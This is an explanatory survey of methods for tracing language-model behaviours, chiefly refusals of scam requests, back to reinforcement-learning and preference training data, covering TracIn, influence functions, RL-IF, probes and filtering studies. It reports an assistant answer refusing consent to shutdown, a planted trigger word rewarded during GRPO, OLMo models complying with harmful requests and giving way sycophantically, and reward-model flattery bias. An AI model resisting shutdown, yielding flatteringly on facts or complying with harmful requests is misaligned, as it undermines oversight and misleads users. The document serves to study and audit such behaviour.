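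| Method | Extra numbers in memory, one 512-token answer | Extra numbers in memory, group of eight | Multiplications, group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the full gradient | 17 million | 17 million | 69 billion |
| Ghost clipping | 0.5 million | 34 million | 172 billion |
| Random projection | 0.3 million | 0.4 million | 1.3 billion |

In tests on texts of 4,096 tokens, Ullah and colleagues measured 98% fewer calculations for this layer than the full gradient requires. Peak memory fell by only 39%, because the layer's inputs and output gradients must still be kept in memory.

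The estimated squared length has a random error. Its standard deviation under the derived distribution is at most √(2/k), or 25% for k = 32, which makes the length itself uncertain by about 12%. That is accurate enough to separate prompts whose signals differ tenfold, but not prompts whose signals differ by a tenth. A refined version of the estimator had about a tenth of the error, but the simple one ran nearly three times as fast on the largest layer.

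### Keeping compressed gradients

Developers can store a compressed copy of each gradient, not just its length. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that captures gradients while existing training programs run, including Hugging Face's GRPO trainer, without changing the trainer's code. In one setting, it compresses each layer's input and the gradient at its output to 64 numbers each per token, so the layer's gradient becomes a 64-by-64 table. For the 196 layers that the library tracks in Qwen2.5-7B, that is about 800,000 numbers per rollout, or 1.6 megabytes at two bytes each.

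Compressed gradients suit GRPO because they can be added. If a prompt's eight rollouts are on different processors, each processor can compress its share with the same random matrices, and the developer can later add the results to get the compressed gradient of the whole group. Adding the lengths of the eight gradients instead would miss any cancellation between them. The library stores each gradient under a code calculated from the model's input. In GRPO that input includes the answer, so each distinct rollout gets its own code, and developers have to record separately which prompt each rollout belongs to.

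The library can also apply Adam's rescaling to each example's gradient. It has to do this during training, because the rescaling depends on the optimizer's state at that step, and before any random projection, because the projection mixes the weights that Adam treats separately. When it rescales gradients, the library keeps a random selection of each gradient's entries instead of using a random projection.

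An ordinary fine-tuning step on Llama-3.2-1B took 89 milliseconds. A step with gradient capture took 146 milliseconds, including the time to score the examples and remove half of them from the update. The relative slowdown would probably be smaller in GRPO, because generating the answers is often the slowest part and gradient capture doesn't affect generation.

Developers could also save the rollouts and calculate the gradients in a separate pass. On four H200 graphics processors, the library captured and scored 613 texts per second for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 50 for a 14-billion one and 6.9 for a 110-billion one, with 512 tokens in each text. At those speeds, the 4,096 rollouts of one large training step would take about 7 seconds, 82 seconds and 10 minutes. The compressed gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model would fill 6.6 gigabytes per step, or 0.4 gigabytes if the developer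 stored only the summed gradient for each of the 256 prompts.

Developers can avoid much of this work because zero-variance groups have no reward gradient to measure. They can sensibly record the rewards at every visit and measure gradients only for a sample of the groups whose rewards differ. Recording only a sample of the rewards could easily miss the one visit that gave the investment scam prompt its signal.

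### Direction and lasting effect

Recording only a gradient's length discards its direction. If one visit to a prompt pushes the weights one way and the next visit pushes them back by the same amount, the recorded total doubles even though the weights end up where they started. Developers also can't tell from a high total whether a fraud prompt taught the model to refuse fraud, end its emails early or apologise more politely. Compressed gradients keep an approximate direction, so developers who store them can later compare them with the gradient of a particular behaviour, such as refusing a fraud request.

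Developers also can't tell from the record whether a change lasted, because later updates from other prompts may have reversed it. A prompt with a high total may still have been unnecessary, because similar prompts could have produced the same change, as with the fake invoice.

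## How can gradients trace a behaviour back to training data?

A developer can find out whether a prompt pushed the model towards or away from a particular behaviour by comparing the direction of the prompt's gradient with that of a second gradient that strengthens the behaviour.

The comparison needs an attribution target, a number that measures the behaviour and varies smoothly with the weights. A refusal rate counted from sampled answers doesn't vary smoothly, so researchers often use a log-probability instead. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied how 200 fine-tuning examples affect refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the log-probability of "I can't" as a stand-in for refusing. This target is narrow, since a model that declines with "Sorry, no" would score badly on it. The team added "I can't provide this." to the start of the refusals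 in their fine-tuning data to match the target.

The basic methods come from supervised learning, where the training examples stay the same throughout the run.

### Leaving out one example

The leave-one-out influence of a training example z is the change in the target when developers retrain the model without it:

LOO(z) = f(θ without z) − f(θ)

Here f is the attribution target and θ is the finished model's weights. In the earlier retraining example, the romance-scam prompt's influence on the refusal rate was −13 percentage points.

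Since retraining once per example costs too much, researchers use gradients to estimate the result.

### Gradient dot products and TracIn

The simplest estimate looks at a single training step. If the step moves the weights by ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the direction of the update, the target changes by approximately:

f(θ + ηg) − f(θ) ≈ η · (∇f(θ) · g)

The term in brackets is a dot product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the products. It is positive when the update strengthens the behaviour, negative when the update weakens it, and zero when the two gradients are at right angles.

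Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, and refuses a test request for a lottery-scam email with probability σ(2a + b), where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Both weights start at 0, so the model refuses half the time. The target is the log-probability of refusing, and its gradient is (1, 0.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, three invented training prompts would have these effects:

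| Training prompt | Update direction g | Length of g | Dot product | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-charity email | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.72 | 0.8 | +0.080 | +0.077 |
| Politer wording | (0.5, −1.0) | 1.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless cheque question | (−0.5, −0.2) | 0.54 | −0.6 | −0.060 | −0.062 |

For the first prompt, the dot product is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the step raises the chance of refusing the lottery scam from 50% to 54%. The prompt about wording has the longest gradient, so it would rank first by gradient length, but it has no effect on this refusal. The harmless question, for which the grader rewards a helpful answer, makes the model slightly more likely to write the scam.

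Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned this calculation into a method called TracIn, which adds up the predicted changes over every step that used the example. In the notation for recording a prompt's gradients, the score is:

TracIn(x) = Σₛ ηₛ · (∇f(θₛ) · gₛ(x))

This is the formula for total gradient length with the length replaced by a dot product. Developers can calculate it from stored compressed gradients if they compress the target's gradient the same way.

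In practice, TracIn usually uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, instead of every training step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this can make the estimates less accurate. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this assumption unrealistic, since real runs use batches and usually a more complex optimizer such as Adam.

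TracIn also differs from leave-one-out influence in a more basic way, because it adds up the effects a prompt had during the actual training run and ignores what other prompts would have done in its absence. The fake-invoice prompt moved the weights towards refusal in twenty steps, so it would probably get a high TracIn score, even though the model retrained without it refused just as often.

### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

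Influence functions estimate the result of retraining more directly. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. For a model trained on N examples, the estimated effect of removing z is:

LOO(z) ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here ℓ(z, θ) is the training loss on z, which training is meant to reduce, so its gradient points away from the direction of learning. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Without its inverse, H⁻¹, the formula would be another dot product of gradients.

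The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. When developers remove an example, the weights no longer have to fit it, so they shift, and the remaining examples limit how far. The weights hardly move in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small shift would make the model much worse on those examples. They can move much further in flat directions, where a shift barely changes the loss.

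Suppose the loss in the two-weight example has a curvature of 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, with no interaction between them. The inverse Hessian divides each update by the matching curvature. The fake-charity update becomes (0.15, 0.8), and its product with the target's gradient falls from 0.8 to 0.55. The wording update becomes (0.125, −2.0), and its product falls from 0 to −0.875. The wording prompt had made refusal more likely through the first weight and less likely through the second. The other data largely cancels the change to the first weight, so the harmful effect through the second remains. A developer who used only the dot product would have judged the prompt harmless because the two effects summed to zero.

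The formula assumes that training has reached a unique best set of weights. Large neural networks have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Some directions then have almost no curvature, and dividing by it would greatly magnify tiny gradients. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to every curvature. Dividing by a curvature of 0.001 magnifies a gradient a thousandfold, but adding λ = 0.1 first reduces that to about tenfold. Researchers also replace H with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, whose curvatures are never negative.

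These changes alter what the formula estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the damped version estimates what would happen if developers adjusted the finished model slightly for or against one example while penalising any other change in its weights and outputs. They point out that influence functions have been poor at predicting what happens when neural networks are actually retrained.

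### EK-FAC and a 52-billion-parameter model

For a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Older methods avoided building it by approximating its product with a gradient iteratively, but they often needed thousands of steps, and each step took at least as much computation as calculating a gradient.

Grosse and colleagues used a shortcut called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, a token's gradient is a product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output, and they first assumed that these two vary independently. The layer's curvature can then be described with two tables, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a layer of 8,192 by 2,048 weights, the two tables have about 71 million entries in total, whereas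 the full table would have 281 trillion.

The two small tables determine a set of directions in the layer's weights. EK-FAC keeps those directions but remeasures the curvature along each one, which corrects part of the error from assuming independence. Damping is then easy because it only adds λ to each measured curvature.

Developers also save work by multiplying the target's gradient by the inverse Hessian first, then taking the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. For ten thousand examples, they compute ten thousand dot products but multiply by the inverse Hessian only once.

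In 2023, EK-FAC let Grosse and colleagues study models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models studied this way before were image models with 300 million. They found EK-FAC about as accurate as the older step-by-step method and far faster. They used it to trace an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential texts included a science-fiction scene about a lonely computer and a story about a man struggling to survive in the desert.

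Influence on a typical answer was spread over many texts. If refusals work the same way, an auditor should expect to trace them to a category of prompts more often than to a single prompt.

The study covered only pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a large body of text, and only one type of layer. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested how the layer restriction affects accuracy, using a very small language model. EK-FAC's accuracy score was 0.612 when it also covered the attention layers and 0.523 when it did not.

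### Finding biased labels in a reward model's data

Influence functions suit reward models well because a reward model learns from a fixed set of human preferences, even when the policy it later scores does not. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies influence functions to reward models to look for two biases in preference labels, one towards long answers and one towards flattery.

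The team took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. To create known errors, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer or, in a second dataset, 4.17% to favour the more flattering one. They trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B. Then they estimated how much each training pair raised or lowered the reward model's loss on a separate set of pairs with trustworthy labels. For length bias, that set contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short.

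A randomly chosen reversed pair has a more harmful score than a randomly chosen ordinary pair 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and methods based on distance or the model's uncertainty gave about 60%. To make the computation feasible, the team approximated the inverse Hessian and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,000.

The method also worked on the dataset's original labels. People checked the 100 pairs with the most harmful length-bias scores and judged 47 of the labels wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. This makes the method useful to a reviewer with limited time, though 38 of the flagged labels were right and 15 were ties.

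A safety team could do the same for fraud. It would write perhaps 50 pairs in which the better answer clearly refuses a scam, then look for the training labels that led the reward model to score the worse answer higher. Min and colleagues found that sets as small as 50 were enough. The pairs should resemble the training data, because the 80% for length bias fell to 62% when the researchers took their pairs from a different public dataset. This analysis would explain only the reward model. To learn which prompts changed the policy, the team would have to trace influence through reinforcement learning itself.

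### When each update changes the next data

In supervised learning, removing one example leaves the others unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so a rollout affects the final model both by changing the weights directly and by changing the later rollouts it trains on.

The investment-scam prompt, which drew one refusal in four visits, shows how much the second effect could matter. Suppose that single refusal raises the model's safe-response rate on the prompt from 1% to 3%. The chance that the next group of eight is mixed then rises from 8% to 22%. Any refusals in later groups would push the policy further, and they would occur partly because of the first one. If developers deleted that first refusal from a log and kept everything after it, they would miss these later effects.

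In GRPO, each rollout's advantage depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in its group. In the group with one refusal and seven fraudulent emails, each email has an advantage of −0.38. If developers remove the refusal and recalculate, the emails' advantages become zero because all seven earn the same reward. A score for the refusal that leaves the other advantages unchanged therefore misses most of the effect of removing it. It makes more sense to attribute behaviour to whole groups or prompts than to single rollouts.

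### Influence within one round of PPO

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of changing data by limiting the analysis to one round of training. In each round of PPO, the policy fills a buffer with new experience and then trains on it. The buffer doesn't change during that training, so the researchers can use TracIn.

The unit of attribution is a record, the smallest item that PPO trains on. A record contains the situation, the policy's action, the reward, the action's log-probability, the value model's prediction and the estimated advantage. For a language model, a record is a prompt with its complete answer.

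They use two targets. One is the log-probability of a particular action a in a situation s:

f_action(θ) = log π(a | s)

The other stands in for the total reward that the policy earns:

f_return(θ) = E[ log π(a | s) · Â(s, a) ]

E is the average over situations and actions from the policy at the start of the round, and Â is the estimated advantage. This target rises when the policy becomes more likely to take actions that turned out better than expected. The researchers don't use the total reward because it varies too much between attempts and because the situations it covers change whenever the policy does.

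A record's score is the dot product of its gradient and the target's gradient, summed over the training steps in the round. A version that needs less compute uses only the weights from the start of the round.

The records that most harmed the total reward had wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a simple game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, the team compared these estimates with more reliable ones averaged over many attempts. The errors were large, and many of the harmful records gave a positive advantage to a bad move or a negative one to a good move.

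Giving a positive advantage to a fraudulent email that the grader missed is the same kind of mistake. f_return might not expose it, because that target uses advantages from the same training data. Hu and colleagues argue that occasional errors average out when training is generally going well, and they saw the scores become unreliable in a round where PPO's performance dipped. But if a grader passes a whole type of fraudulent email every time, the errors don't average out, and f_return would count those emails as helpful. An auditor can avoid this by using f_action with an answer that people have confirmed is a refusal.

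The team also removed harmful records before training in each round, which cut the number of rounds needed to match ordinary PPO by 20–67% across six games and control tasks. Removing records at random did worse than ordinary training, so the scores identify harmful records better than chance.

They then applied the filter to a language model, GPT-Neo 2.7B. The model continued short pieces of text, and a classifier rewarded continuations that weren't toxic. Removing every continuation with a negative score discarded about half the data and cut the time per round from 88 seconds to 45, including about 2 seconds to calculate the scores. The filtered run matched ordinary PPO in about a third of the rounds and a sixth of the time. It converged at a higher reward in about a quarter of the time, and the resulting model was also less toxic on a different dataset judged by a different classifier.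 *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a similar filter for training language models with PPO.

Faster training is good evidence that the scores separate useful answers from harmful ones on average, but it doesn't test any individual score. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so an auditor can't treat them as estimates of what would happen if a record were left out of training.

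### RL-IF and influence across rounds

A record can look harmful within one round but prove useful later. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that some records from a simulated moon landing had negative scores over a single round, even though they steadied the lander in the long run.

They define influence across rounds with a thought experiment. Developers remove one use of one sample from one training step and replay the rest of the run, letting the policy generate new data whenever it normally would. The influence is the target's value at the end of the replay minus its value at the end of the original run. This is leave-one-out influence that also includes the effect of changes in later data.

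Their method, RL-IF, estimates the result without a replay by following a small change in the weights, Δ, through the rest of training. Removing the sample z from a batch of b samples starts the change at:

Δ = (η/b) · ∇ℓ(z)

Each later step then transforms it:

new Δ = A · (previous Δ) + B · (Δ at the start of the round)

The matrix A describes the optimization effect, which is how later training steps shrink or enlarge a change already in the weights. It equals I − ηH, where I leaves a change as it is and H is the average Hessian for the batch. The matrix B describes the sampling effect. It combines the gradient of each later sample with the rate at which a change in the policy makes that sample more or less likely. B is zero for the rest of the round in which the sample being traced was used, because the policy has already collected that round's data. Finally, the method takes the dot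 product of Δ with the target's gradient.

The two-weight model shows what A does. With curvatures of 4 and 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step keeps 60% of a change in the first weight and 95% of a change in the second, so 8% and 77% remain after five steps. The fake-charity prompt had raised the log-probability of refusing by about 0.08, and only 0.02 of that is left if the target's gradient stays the same. The wording prompt had no effect at first, so TracIn would give it a score of zero, but after five steps it has lowered the log-probability by about 0.035.

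To test RL-IF, Liu and colleagues used two simulated robots, a four-legged one called Ant and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 records from two consecutive rounds of PPO and retrained without each subset 32 times, collecting new data as the policy changed. They then measured how well the summed scores of a subset predicted the effect of removing it. A rank correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than chance:

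| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF does better than TracIn, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak and accounts for only 4–5% of the variation in the ranking of the subsets. Run-to-run noise in the retraining may explain some of the rest. Even so, scores from two control tasks over two rounds give an auditor little reason to trust the ranking of individual fraud prompts in a language model trained for thousands of steps.

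The sampling effect made almost no difference on these tasks. Liu and colleagues also prove that the relative error from ignoring it grows only slowly with the number of rounds if the learning rate falls steadily and the loss doesn't curve too sharply. But the sampling effect did matter in FrozenLake, where the researchers removed single samples. The correlation with the measured effect was 0.69 for full RL-IF, 0.46 without the sampling effect and 0.54 for TracIn, though the last two figures are quite uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.16.

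Safety training on a rare refusal may be closer to FrozenLake than to the robots, because one refusal can greatly change the chance of seeing another. RL-IF could still miss this if adapted to GRPO, because it estimates the sampling effect from the later samples that the policy produced. If all of those are fraudulent emails with an advantage of zero, their gradients are zero and so is the estimate, even though the first refusal made later refusals more likely.

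For their language-model test, Liu and colleagues again used GPT-Neo 2.7B and a toxicity reward. They trained for two rounds, scored the data, went back to the starting weights and trained again without the worst samples. Each step took about 1.5 times as long as in ordinary training, but the model reduced toxicity more than three times as fast overall, and more than twice as fast as with the filter of Hu and colleagues. The comparison with the older filter may be unfair, because Liu and colleagues used a discard ratio of 10% for both methods, whereas Hu and colleagues had removed every answer with a negative score. Neither team checked the language model's scores against retraining.

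### A planted behaviour in GRPO

Hu's and Liu's methods were built for PPO. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested gradient methods on GRPO. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a few supervised examples that linked two made-up words, "frobnitz" and "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". Nautiyal knew which rollouts had received the bonus, and could therefore check whether attribution methods found them.

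The methods mostly found the steps where the model learned something, whatever it was, because the bonus had made rewards differ within groups. Ranking the training steps by their likely contribution found the rewarded rollouts at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking them by gradient length, which uses no target, worked as well or better in two of the three runs.

Scores for individual rollouts were unstable. Nautiyal measured how often a rollout containing the planted word scored above one without it in the same group, after correcting for how natural each text was to the model. It did so 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where chance is 50%. When he sampled new answers from the second model, the rate fell from 62% to 53%. The model was small and the behaviour artificial, but an auditor should still repeat this kind of analysis on several runs and compare it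 with a ranking by gradient length.

In all three runs, the gradient for the planted word alone pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from real answers containing that word. A target that placed the word at the start of an answer didn't work. For refusals, this suggests that developers should build the target from refusals the model itself writes, and score the few tokens that decline the request separately from the rest of the answer.

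### Prompts with no gradient

All of these scores start from the gradient of the training data. If a GRPO prompt only ever gave zero-variance groups, its reward gradient is zero, and so is the dot product of that gradient with any target. The result is still zero after multiplying by an inverse Hessian. Tracking the prompt's effect through later rounds also gives zero, because RL-IF starts from Δ = 0.

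The prompt can still get a score from the KL penalty, which *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes is the only term left in such a group's gradient. That score measures how the pull towards the reference model affects refusals, and it doesn't depend on the grader's verdicts. In PPO, errors in the value model can also produce a score.

Attribution therefore can't distinguish a forged-cheque prompt that the model always refuses from an investment-scam prompt that it always helps with. Both get a reward-based score of zero for every target. If an auditor traces the finished model's refusals back to training prompts, neither will appear in the results.

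Gradients from the run also cannot show what a skipped category would have taught the model, because that would depend on refusals the policy never wrote. An auditor could write such a refusal by hand, calculate its gradient and use an influence function to estimate the effect of adding it to the training data. But this would estimate the benefit of supervised fine-tuning on a new example, and the result would depend on the auditor's wording.

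## Do cheaper tracing methods work, and does removing the data change the model?

Gradient attribution is slow and often noisy, so researchers have looked for faster ways to find the data behind a behaviour. One is a probe, which compares the model's internal activity on a training example with its activity when it shows the behaviour. Another is an AI judge that reads each example and rates how likely it is to teach the behaviour. A third compares rewards to see whether a grader scored outputs with the behaviour higher than those without it.

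Each of these methods only identifies data that may have shaped the behaviour. To test whether it did, researchers edit that data, retrain from the same starting weights and measure the behaviour again. They also need a control run that removes the same number of examples at random, because training on less data can weaken a behaviour whichever examples are missing.

### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

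The research institute Ai2 publishes the training data and checkpoints for its OLMo language models, so outsiders can edit the data and repeat a single stage of training. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it complied with them when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but still refused them without one. Nobody had planted this behavior, so tracing it is a more realistic test than using a dataset that researchers have poisoned on purpose.

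To build the probe, Xiao and Aranguri had another model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 for which only the DPO model gave a harmful answer, and only when the request included a formatting instruction. For each request, they ran the harmful answer and the earlier model's refusal through the earlier model and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They subtracted the refusal's activations from the harmful answer's to get a direction, then averaged the 150 directions to get the probe.

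For each of the 378,000 DPO pairs, they likewise subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's. They then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If the probe were (2, 1), a pair with the difference (3, 1) would score 0.99 and a pair with the difference (−1, 2) would score 0.

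As a first check, they added the probe to the earlier model's activations while it was answering. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present, so the probe had captured this particular habit and not harmful compliance in general. Then they edited the data and repeated the DPO stage:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
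|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The experiment shows that such reversed pairs can significantly damage the model.

The later methods could have produced larger reductions without finding more of the cause. Swapping the labels removes the push towards harmful answers and adds an equal push towards refusal, so the result combines the effect of removing the original data with the effect of training the model to refuse. The third method removes far more data than the first, which removes 8% of the dataset. It drops every pair that includes an answer from any of four models. Twenty models wrote the answers, so if they all contributed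 equally, this would remove about 37% of the dataset.

There were side effects. Swapping slightly lowered scores on school maths problems. Both removing and swapping the top pairs slightly increased needless refusals.

Goodfire compared the probe with an AI judge, which ranked pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer was, and with a gradient method called LESS. The probe gave the largest reduction when the team removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods gave larger reductions than the probe when the team removed the fewest pairs. This version of LESS is a weak proxy for gradient methods in general because it trained a small set of added weights on 5% of the data and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

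Ranking the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 requests that both the probe and LESS relied on. To find them, two models answered each of 8,000 candidates 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without, and GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers, over four times as many as the judge scored in the whole training set. The probe is cheap for an auditor who already has good examples of the behaviour or wants to search many datasets for the same behaviour.

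### Why a probe can stand in for a gradient

Comparing activations can work even though it involves no training step. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows how the comparison relates to influence functions.

They start by changing the attribution target. Instead of the log-probability of a particular answer, they use the strength of a concept inside the model:

f_v(x) = v · a(x)

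Here a(x) is the model's activations at one layer for the text x, and v is the probe direction. This avoids a known weakness of ordinary influence functions, which often pick out training examples that merely share words with the test answer. If g(z) is the direction in which training on example z moves the weights, the influence of z on the concept is:

score(z) = ∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The first shortcut is to drop H⁻¹, which leaves a dot product of gradients. Both gradients pass through the layer's activations, so by the chain rule the dot product becomes:

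score(z) ≈ vᵀ · (J_x J_zᵀ) · g_a(z)

J_x and J_z are tables of how much each weight changes each activation, J_x for the test text and J_z for the training example z. The term g_a(z) is the direction in which training on z pushes the activations. Most of the computation goes into calculating the J tables. Kowal and colleagues replace the product of the two tables with the identity matrix, which leaves v · g_a(z).

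Training pushes the model from the answer it would have given, y′, towards the answer in the data, y. They therefore approximate the push by the difference between the activations for those two answers:

score(z) ≈ v · [a(x_z, y) − a(x_z, y′)]

This is called the projection difference. Goodfire's score closely resembles it but uses the rejected answer of a DPO pair in place of y′. Another version, the vector filter, takes even less compute because it drops y′ and uses only v · a(x_z, y).

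Each shortcut loses information. A score computed without the curvature doesn't account for how the rest of the data constrains the weights, and one computed without the J tables doesn't account for whether the two texts depend on the same weights. The vector filter doesn't measure whether the model would already have given the answer in the data. For example, a model that refuses every forged-cheque request would learn almost nothing from another refusal, but a filter for refusals would still rank that example highly.

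The vector filter and the projection difference are much faster than the other two methods. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference took 142, compared with 1,170 for full Concept Influence and 1,161 for an ordinary influence function. The last two figures don't include the time to calculate the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmless examples and half harmful ones. The harmful half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, misaligned opinions or faulty maths, depending on the dataset. Removing the highest-ranked examples made the models substantially less malicious, according to an AI judge. Training only on the highest-ranked examples made them more malicious than training on everything. With insecure code, the judge's score rose from about 1 to about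 10 out of 100.

Full Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The versions that needed less compute did well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as the bad medical advice did. On the faulty maths, which does not look malicious, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. These simpler methods are therefore more likely to work for an auditor tracing fraud refusals back to fraud prompts, since the two are similar. An auditor asking whether the maths data weakened those refusals should use gradients.

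The team also tried a real dataset of human-written conversations. Training on all of it raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. Filtering did make the model safer, but only slightly, because the model was rarely malicious to begin with.

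### When removing the data changes nothing

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, expected similar success and didn't get it. Their methods did work on a planted dataset, which combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained:

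| Ranking method | Harmful share of removed examples | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97% | 0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad advice by reading it. EK-FAC, the most compute-intensive gradient method tested, barely beat random removal. It caught slightly more of the harmful examples than the activation comparison but left twice as much misalignment, so some examples probably contribute much more to misalignment than others.

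They then tested behaviours that nobody had planted. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from its real training data and chose seven behaviours, including refusing harmful requests, using bold text, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% of examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and compared the result with random removal. In a second round, they removed 25%.

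Refusal fell clearly more than it did with random removal, but almost no other behaviour did. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model use such phrases less often. Deleting the bold markers from the training text didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either. One probe seemed to work on the habit of citing ethical frameworks, but that retrained model scored like an untrained one on every behaviour, so the training had probably failed.

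Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The behaviours may come from faint patterns spread across all the data, so no small part of it is responsible. Or the model may have learned them before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant character that almost any fine-tuning brings out.

They favour the second for OLMo 3, whose earlier training had already included reasoning and assistant-style text. When they fine-tuned only on coding problems, the other behaviours still appeared, though some were weaker. Refusal didn't increase at all. It came back when they supplemented the coding data with the examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal. Showing both that removing the data weakens refusal and that adding it restores refusal is much stronger evidence than either result alone.

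Both explanations may be partly right. To reduce the effect of earlier training, the team repeated the experiment for two behaviours, starting from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on assistant-style text. Removing the data then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but still less well than the team had expected.

The study's small scale limits what we can conclude. Rosser and Lee used only 1% of the fine-tuning data and trained added weights instead of the whole model. The resulting model gave a usable assistant answer in 49% of cases, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. A run this short may bring out what the model learned earlier and add little, which would make their second explanation look better than it should. But a full run has far more examples of each behaviour, so removing a tenth of them might matter even less.

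Other evidence suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to small runs. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) also found that filtering fine-tuning data often works poorly for Gemini models. A companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and found very similar results on safety tests. An auditor who looked only at Gemini's reinforcement learning prompts would therefore probably miss most of what shaped its refusals, though the researchers don't extend this finding to other companies' models.

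### A cause spread over the whole dataset

If removing data doesn't change the model, that doesn't prove the data had no influence. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a behavior that certainly came from the training data, though no small set of examples was responsible.

OLMo 3 7B sometimes gave way when challenged on factual questions that it could answer correctly. It did so 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. Removing the 60,000 DPO pairs that Goodfire's probe method ranked highest, out of 260,000, hardly changed this habit. Reading the data didn't explain it either, since only 11 examples had a user correcting a fact, and in none of them did the model wrongly give way.

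The cause was which models wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the small Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The large model gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO trains a model to be more like the source of the preferred answers and less like the source of the rejected ones, apparently even in traits that no individual answer shows. The model gave way 35% of the time when Blank and colleagues trained it on these pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when they swapped the labels.

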